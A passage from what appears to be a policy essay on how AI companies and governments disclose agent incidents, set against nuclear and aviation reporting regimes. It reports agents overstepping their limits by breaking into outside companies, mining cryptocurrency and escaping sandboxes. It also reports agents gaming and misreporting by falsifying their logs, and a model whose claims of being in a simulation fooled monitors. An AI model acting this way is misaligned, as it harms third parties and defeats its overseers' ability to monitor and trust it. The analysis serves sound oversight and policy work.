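Alibaba's researchers had disclosed an earlier incident almost in passing, in a long technical paper posted at the end of December 2025 about training an AI agent called ROME. They wrote that the company's cloud firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. The passage attracted wide press attention only in March 2026.

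The researchers published the facts themselves, so this was not concealment. But other developers could easily have missed the warning, much as few people noticed the two 1958 scientific papers that mentioned polonium from the Windscale fire.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public heard | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | An alert at OpenAI, after the victim had gone public |
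| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | 9 September | Gathering records for METR |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI, 28 July | 4 August | AISI's own security alert |
| Meta | By early August 2026 | Unclear | 5 August | A press report |
| Google | May 2026 | Unclear | 18 September | A press report |
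| Alibaba | By December 2025 | Alibaba's cloud firewall | December 2025 (paper); March 2026 (press) | The researchers' own paper |

### Were the companies afraid of looking careless?

OpenAI's quick admission is weak evidence of openness, because the company would have had trouble keeping the accident secret and probably had little to gain from trying. Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their records.

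Anthropic's case is a better test because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. It still told them, three days after finding the incidents. This is evidence against a strong fear of looking careless, although Irregular also had to know about the incidents, which made them harder to hide.

Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed their incidents after OpenAI had. Anthropic's timing seems to have a simple explanation, since the company says it did not know about its incidents until OpenAI's case prompted it to look. Going second may also have been easier, because the second company to disclose attracts less blame than the first, particularly if its own case seems milder. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, people were bound to ask other developers what they had found, as investors had asked other banks after Citibank reported its bad loans. Meta and Google may have felt this pressure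 and still held back until a journalist called, or they may have been partway through an investigation, and their confirmations are consistent with both possibilities.

An AI company can also have a motive for disclosure that no reactor operator had, because news that its model has hacked three companies is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the model is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure was worry or marketing, and quotes one of the firm's analysts joking that Anthropic's message was "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The disclosure was rather poor advertising, since Anthropic stressed that its models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. But Anthropic also argues for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and frightening incidents support that argument. A company in this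 position may lose less by admitting an incident than the Soviet government would have.

The admissions also had drawbacks. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and would cause problems with customers.

OpenAI also took a legal risk by publishing so much. Its technical report describes how staff let the tests continue after the June alert, which could help a lawyer argue that the attack was foreseeable. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. However, Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI said anything, so silence would probably not have protected OpenAI for long.

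OpenAI seems to have considered liability from the start. Its report mentions outside experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers because this can help keep the findings out of court. A company may leave out the same facts whether it fears a lawsuit or fears looking careless, so an omission alone rarely shows the motive.

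These cases are limited evidence about states, because private companies own the models in all of them and none involves a military or classified system, where secrecy would probably be the default. The sample is also biased. It excludes any incident that a company successfully hid, so the table can't be used to estimate what share of incidents come to light. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and in July it urged companies to keep systematic records of them.

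### Evidence in the developer's own logs

Anyone with the right instruments could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, but when an AI agent misbehaves, most of the evidence is in its logs, the records of its actions and written reasoning, which its developer usually holds. Outsiders could not have seen the agents take over OpenAI's software store in June or Alibaba's processors mine cryptocurrency.

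Victims can sometimes notice an incident themselves, but their chances are not very good. Hugging Face caught its intruder because it was using AI to sort through security alerts, and it then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. Many companies could not have detected the intruder this way or run their own model to investigate.

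Even a victim that detects an attack may not be able to tell where it came from. Scientists worked out from a single air filter what kind of reactor had produced the 2017 ruthenium, whereas Hugging Face could not say in its first announcement which AI model had attacked it. It later found OpenAI's server address in its evidence, so it might eventually have identified the company without help. Other outsiders saw even less. When one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 real systems ran it before the repository automatically removed it about an hour later, treating it as ordinary malware.

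The developer may not notice an incident either if nobody reads the logs. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally checked only a sample of its test records, after the tests were over. As a result, an incident from January went unnoticed until August. A developer that does not look for incidents does not know of any to conceal, much like a government that avoids testing for a disease.

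An agent can also make its own logs less reliable. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it examined, replacing the command they had actually run with a different one. All the falsification it saw was on a small scale. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on its own incidents, some of the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements, in its written reasoning, that it was in a simulation and so concluded that no real harm was taking place.

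## Could rivalry between governments keep AI warnings from crossing borders?

Companies chose when to reveal most of the AI break-ins of 2026, and nothing suggests that a government tried to prevent disclosure. A government might be less willing to allow disclosure if the accident were its own or if the news would help a rival.

Governments treat AI as a contest, and each accuses its rival of carelessness. According to the argument that rivalry would suppress warnings, admitting an accident would seem to confirm the accusation, so officials would classify it, and the rival, which runs similar systems, would never learn what went wrong. The argument is mainly about the United States and China, which make the most powerful models, and some of its steps are much more convincing than others.

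### From a contest to a secret

The United States and China are rivals in AI. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their own models on the output of American ones (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. Presidents Trump and Xi had a very friendly hour of talks in Shenzhen that November, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American limits on advanced AI chips.

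There is less evidence that the two governments accuse each other of carelessness. The September accusation was about theft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", but a rival can be dangerous without being careless. A consultant who spoke to Lim and Kok thought China's main complaint was that Americans see AI as a zero-sum game. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asks for more coordination on AI safety and does not mention the American models that had broken into other organisations' computers. Official summaries leave a lot out, but Beijing could have used those break-ins to portray Washington as reckless if it had wanted to.

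Governments have admitted so little that it is hard to test whether an admission would do serious damage. A case involving a company and a friendly government offers some evidence. On 18 June, an OpenAI model entered a restricted part of an Australian website for Medicare statistics during a training exercise. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the company told the agency responsible on 10 September and said it had found no sign that the model reached anyone's individual records. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the warning went to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

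The dates do not show how long OpenAI had known. But Australia is an American ally, so rivalry between governments is a poor explanation for the delay. A warning can also fail to cross a border because nobody has worked out whom to call. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest that the Australian government was slow too. Since Albanese objected to the lateness as well as the breach, an earlier message would probably have done OpenAI less harm.

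Officials can easily classify an accident only if the government controls the technology. Private companies own the models that escaped in 2026, and a government cannot make secret what a company has already published. Armies and intelligence agencies also use AI, and an accident in one of their systems would normally be secret by default, whatever officials think of their rivals.

Rivalry between governments may block some AI warnings, but published ones can still cross borders. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a Chinese laboratory could well run into the behaviour that METR found at OpenAI, where agents attacked an outside company to learn how a test was graded. Chinese engineers could read METR's report as easily as American ones could, but they would miss whatever companies share privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the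 Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, attacks on their models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, could not establish how the agreement works in practice.

### Is China the greater danger?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2023 that the worst AI accident is most likely to come from China. They say the Chinese government rushes new technology and then hides the disasters that follow. In an extract published by CNAS (2023), they wrote that the AI race "would not be the first time Beijing's desire to hasten progress invited disaster." Joe, introducing their case in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, suggested that limits on China's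 chips might make an AI disaster less likely. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a later CNAS report, also focuses on the dangers of Chinese systems.

China's late reporting of SARS in 2003 supports them.

But open societies also conceal information about accidents. Harold Macmillan recalled copies of the Penney report on the Windscale fire to keep the US Congress from reading it, and the CIA kept its reports on the Kyshtym accident secret for almost 20 years. Still, British officials stopped the distribution of contaminated milk within two days of the fire, while Soviet families near Chernobyl went on drinking it. Drexel and Kelley are probably right that people living near an accident are safer in a country with a free press and an opposition. A laboratory across the Pacific, however, mostly needs to know the technical causes, which Macmillan was reluctant to show a foreign government.

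The record of AI accidents so far doesn't show whether rivalry keeps warnings from crossing borders. Nearly all the publicly known accidents happened at American companies or at a British institute. American companies may have had more accidents because their models were slightly ahead, or Chinese companies may have hidden theirs. Alibaba, however, published its cryptocurrency incident without being asked. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in the institute's survey that it had a 24-hour arrangement for contacting government agencies and had held at least one full emergency drill in the past year. This self-report is modest evidence, but it is a reason not to judge a company's habits by its nationality.

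If Drexel and Kelley are right about Beijing, chip limits might prevent some accidents, because China would have fewer powerful systems that could go wrong. But the limits would also give Chinese officials another reason to expect foreigners to use any admission against them. Neighbours gain most from making admissions less damaging when a government is inclined to hide accidents.

### What if the other side already knew?

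If American intelligence learned that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model for a day, making this public would embarrass Beijing and strengthen the case for chip limits. It might also reveal that American spies had been reading the laboratory's files.

News of a Chinese AI accident could make Americans more afraid of their own AI companies. CNAS warned in 2025 that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and hold back American innovation. Its examples included nuclear accidents abroad, such as Fukushima, after which Germany gave up its 17 reactors. By September 2026, according to Lim and Kok, leading figures in AI were arguing over whether to slow development for safety, and Amodei had called for a slowdown. An official who opposed a slowdown would have little reason to publicise a Chinese accident that seemed to justify one.

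The same news could have the opposite effect, though. People who want American companies to go faster could present a Chinese accident as proof that a careless rival must not win. After Chernobyl, nobody in the West argued for building reactors more quickly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, but AI is a race in a way that nuclear power was not by then. Rivals are therefore somewhat less likely to keep quiet about an AI accident than they were about Kyshtym, at least while the government in power favours speed.

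Beijing would face a similar choice about an American accident. According to Lim and Kok, China objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up, and publicity about accidents encourages such measures. This is still a prediction, because no public evidence shows either government keeping quiet about an AI accident in the other country.

### What companies must report by law

Several governments have stopped relying on companies' goodwill. The table gives the main duties as they stood in late 2026:

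| Rules | What companies must report | How fast | To whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure | 2 to 15 days | National regulators | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
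| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York | Similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| China, generative AI services | Illegal content and users' misuse | "Promptly" | Internet regulator and other authorities | 2023 |
| China, cybersecurity | Larger incidents affecting networks or data | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the organisation | Internet regulator, police or industry regulator | November 2025 |

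The EU's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to the two dates in the table, The National Law Review reported that month. In practice, this also delays the duty to report these systems' accidents.

The reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models matters most for accidents like those of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to send regulators a timeline of the incident, the harm done, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in press reports and research papers, and give outsiders a way to report them. All of this would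 give a regulator early notice of an accident and a technical lesson from it. It is less clear how far the duty covers tests of unreleased models.

California's law is narrower than it sounds. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the law covers the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and some agents falsified their records, but they did so during a test of hacking.

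China's rules on generative AI mostly cover what a model writes. They require providers to remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities, but they do not apply to models that a company has not offered to the public. They probably would not have covered Alibaba's agent, which mined cryptocurrency during training. China's cybersecurity rules might have covered a more damaging case of the same kind, and their deadlines are far shorter than any in Europe or America.

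These laws do little about military accidents. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and California's definition of a catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the public. Armed forces may have their own internal reporting, but these laws would not require a government to tell outsiders about an accident with one of its AI weapons.

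These laws also don't require a government to warn another country. The EU comes closest in effect, because a foreign company that sells a powerful model in Europe must send its reports to Brussels. The news therefore crosses a border without any agreement between governments, but EU confidentiality rules limit how much regulators can pass on. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but its emergency office may forward them to the federal government and must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A yearly summary can pass on a technical lesson, though it comes too late to serve as a warning.

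Chinese rules from 2021 forbid giving details of an unpublished software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December of that year, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. One of the company's engineers had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the company had told the American foundation that maintains it without promptly telling the ministry. Telling the foundation was legal and useful, but a Chinese engineer who found a dangerous fault in an AI system today would still be wise to tell the government first.

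### Learning from near misses in the air

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hillside in Virginia because its crew had misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, responded by inviting pilots to report near misses. Few pilots trusted an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports because it had no power to punish anyone.

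In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting his own mistake to NASA. He had clipped a corner of restricted airspace because another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, and he took "remain clear" to mean he was cleared to enter. NASA kept his name from the regulator, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity from penalties for an unintended violation. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, puts them in a public database and sends out bulletins that any pilot can read.

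Accascina wrote about this in response to a proposal from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software projects. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would let companies that build or use AI report failures, mainly in security, without each report turning into a lawsuit or a scandal. He supports the idea but thinks the design lacks an equivalent of NASA. The participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". The draft mentions publishing some findings, subject to safety, and he fears companies will treat embarrassment as a safety concern. He would keep the reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company can review.

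His point about access matters for warnings between countries, because if only members receive the lessons, a developer in a country with no member won't learn them, and its accident could later harm the members too. He wants public bodies such as the OECD and the UN to help define the categories and distribute the findings.

The OECD's common reporting format would make it easier to share warnings across borders, because a regulator in one country could read a report from another without first working out what its terms meant. Seven of the format's 29 items are compulsory, but no country has to use the format, and China is not an OECD member. The OECD also runs an AI incidents monitor, but it relies on news reports and so misses incidents that companies have kept out of the news. The UN, which includes China, may be a better place to share lessons that both sides need.

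### Would immunity protect the careless?

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, objected that pilots file reports partly because they get immunity, and that lawmakers would struggle to justify offering AI companies the same after a summer of break-ins. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, but outsiders cannot observe an AI company this way. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists, which does not really answer either point.

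Immunity can weaken the reason to be careful. In the earlier example, admitting an accident costs 10 and being caught hiding it costs 30. If immunity halves the cost of admission, hiding the accident is the better choice only when the chance of being caught is below one sixth, rather than one third. But a company that expects to pay 5 for an accident rather than 10 also has less reason to spend money preventing one.

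The aviation rules are stricter than the objection implies. A pilot must file within ten days to receive immunity, which does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The FAA can still record the violation when it waives the penalty, and it can act on evidence from other sources because only the report is protected. Airlines must separately report accidents to federal investigators.

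An AI version could divide cases in the same way. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face harmed another company, so OpenAI would have received no immunity for it. The alert of 27 June, when staff found agents exchanging messages and probing the network, would have suited a confidential report. An outside expert who read that report might have advised stopping the tests, two weeks before the break-in. A company that reported a near miss and then ignored it could lose its protection if an accident followed.

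Flores's second point is harder to answer. An accident that nobody outside the company can see is unlikely to be discovered, so the company may prefer to stay silent even if admitting it would do little harm. Immunity probably has to be combined with inspections of the company's logs, or with protection for employees who report accidents their employer won't.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

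No regulator can offer a government immunity for admitting an accident, because the penalty comes from rivals and voters, and a rival cannot reliably promise not to take advantage of the admission. Governments can only try to make such admissions routine or keep them private.

christian.r (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed a direct line for such cases more than two years before the two governments agreed on one. American researchers also prepared some of the ground. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to China, shortly before a Trump–Xi summit in May, to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. The leaders talked about an official dialogue at that summit but did not set one up. The first session took place in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*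 (2026).

On 26 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a channel for "SI incidents" (from "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term), while it quotes the Chinese State Council as announcing one for "AI incidents". If the American term turns out to mean only the most advanced systems, the two governments could disagree about which accidents the channel covers.

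Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that each government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two sides were to share testing methods. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had said what would require an alert, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a message arrived. Two days later, Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the channel. The 1986 nuclear convention also left its threshold vague.

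A government would have a strong reason to use the channel if an accident could be mistaken for an attack. If an American model broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, for example, Chinese officials might well think the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, EconoTimes reports. Washington would much rather look careless than hostile, so concern about its image, which usually discourages disclosure, would give it a reason to speak. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system requires the two sides only to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same things, not to trust each other first.

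A warning works only if the rival government answers and believes it. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and many people in China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. A call about an AI accident would be more convincing if the two sides had already told each other about minor ones, and if the caller could supply logs. Sharing logs could be awkward, because they may reveal how a company trains and tests its models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

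When an accident stays inside the laboratory, a government has no need to warn others to prevent a misunderstanding. An agent that escapes its sandbox but gets no further than its developer's servers would not alarm a foreign government, yet the technical lesson could be just as useful to engineers in the other country. Governments would probably never share that lesson through a channel designed for crises. Published reports are a better route, and so are exchanges like SAFE if they admit foreign members or publish what they learn.

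Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that governments would use the channel effectively. The channel also depends on companies, because Bessent cannot warn Beijing about an accident he has not heard of, but Lim and Kok note that private companies have no part in it. California's law gives a developer up to 15 days to report an incident that puts nobody in imminent danger, and the report goes to an emergency office in Sacramento.
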